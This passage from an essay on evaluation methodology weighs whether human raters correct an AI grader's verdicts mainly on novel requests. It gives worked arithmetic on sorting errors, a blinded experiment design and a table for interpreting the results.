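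Sorting errors can eliminate most of the benefit of human review. In the earlier example, a rater who saw exactly the 500 novel requests gained a net 70 correct verdicts a day. Suppose an imperfect sorter flags 70% of the novel requests but also 10% of the 9,500 familiar ones. The rater now sees 1,300 requests (350 novel and 950 familiar), about 80 of which are exceptions. At the same error rates, the rater corrects about 72 errors and adds about 61, so the net gain falls to about 10 while the workload more than doubles.

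### An experiment that would test the claim

A developer could test the claim by sorting requests before anyone judges the answers. Two or more people who know the policy well would put each request into one of four groups: familiar, on a topic that the policy omits, containing an unusual fact that might matter, or worded in a way the grader probably hasn't seen. The sorters shouldn't see any verdicts. If they did, they might call a request novel because the grader got it wrong, which would make the claim true by definition. For the same reason, they should mark an unusual fact without deciding whether it reverses the verdict.

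Computers could help detect unfamiliar wording. Alloula and colleagues estimated how familiar a text was by counting how often its words appeared in a large collection of web pages. About 25% of the words in their requests with new slang didn't appear there, compared with 3% in their multilingual set. The measure misses old words with new meanings, so people would still have to check for those.

Next, raters and the grader would judge the same responses independently. The raters shouldn't see the grader's verdict or advice, because seeing an AI's suggestions may reduce the independence that makes raters worth consulting. When Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

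A second language model should also judge the responses, using the raters' general instructions but not the policy. If this model catches as many exceptions as the raters do, the advantage comes from judging holistically, and a developer can get it without human raters.

Without knowing who gave which verdict, a separate panel would then rule on the disagreements and a random sample of the other cases. It would judge separately what the policy requires and what is right. It would need specialists for some requests, such as a toxicologist for the one about the toddler.

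The main result would be override precision in each group. If raters disagree with the grader on 15% of requests, 700 requests per group would produce about 105 disagreements, enough to estimate precision to within about ten percentage points. Real exceptions may be too rare to fill the groups from ordinary traffic, so the developer might have to write some. One useful design would present the same request in three versions: a plain question about a toxic dose, the question plus a toddler who has swallowed the medicine, and the question plus a toddler asleep in the next room. Good raters should change their verdict only when the toddler has swallowed the medicine. A rater who also changes it for the sleeping toddler is reacting to the mention of a child.

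The table shows how a developer might use the results, assuming for simplicity that both kinds of error are equally bad.

| Raters' overrides | Effect on the claim | Use of raters' time |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right on novel requests, mostly wrong on familiar ones | Supports it | Review novel requests and let the grader decide the rest |
| Mostly right on both | Raters help, but not mainly because of novelty | Review both, and look for repeated grader errors to fix |
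| Mostly right on familiar requests, mostly wrong on novel ones | Refutes it | Review familiar requests and send novel ones to specialists |
| Mostly wrong on both | Refutes it | Stop overrides and have raters suggest changes to the policy |
| Right on novel requests, but no more often than the model without a policy | Supports holistic judgment, not human raters | Use the second model, with people checking a sample |

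Results might also differ by type of novelty. If raters did well on requests with decisive facts but badly on those with unfamiliar slang, a developer could have them review the first group and pay people who know the slang to write explanations for the grader.

"Mainly" can also refer to either the benefit per request or the total benefit. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests are novel, and review corrects a net 10 errors per 100 of them, or 20 in all. If review of the other 9,800 corrects a net 1 error per 100, that comes to 98. A developer who can afford to review everything would then get most of the benefit from familiar requests. But reviewing a novel request does ten times as much good on average, so a developer who can afford only a few raters should start with the novel ones.
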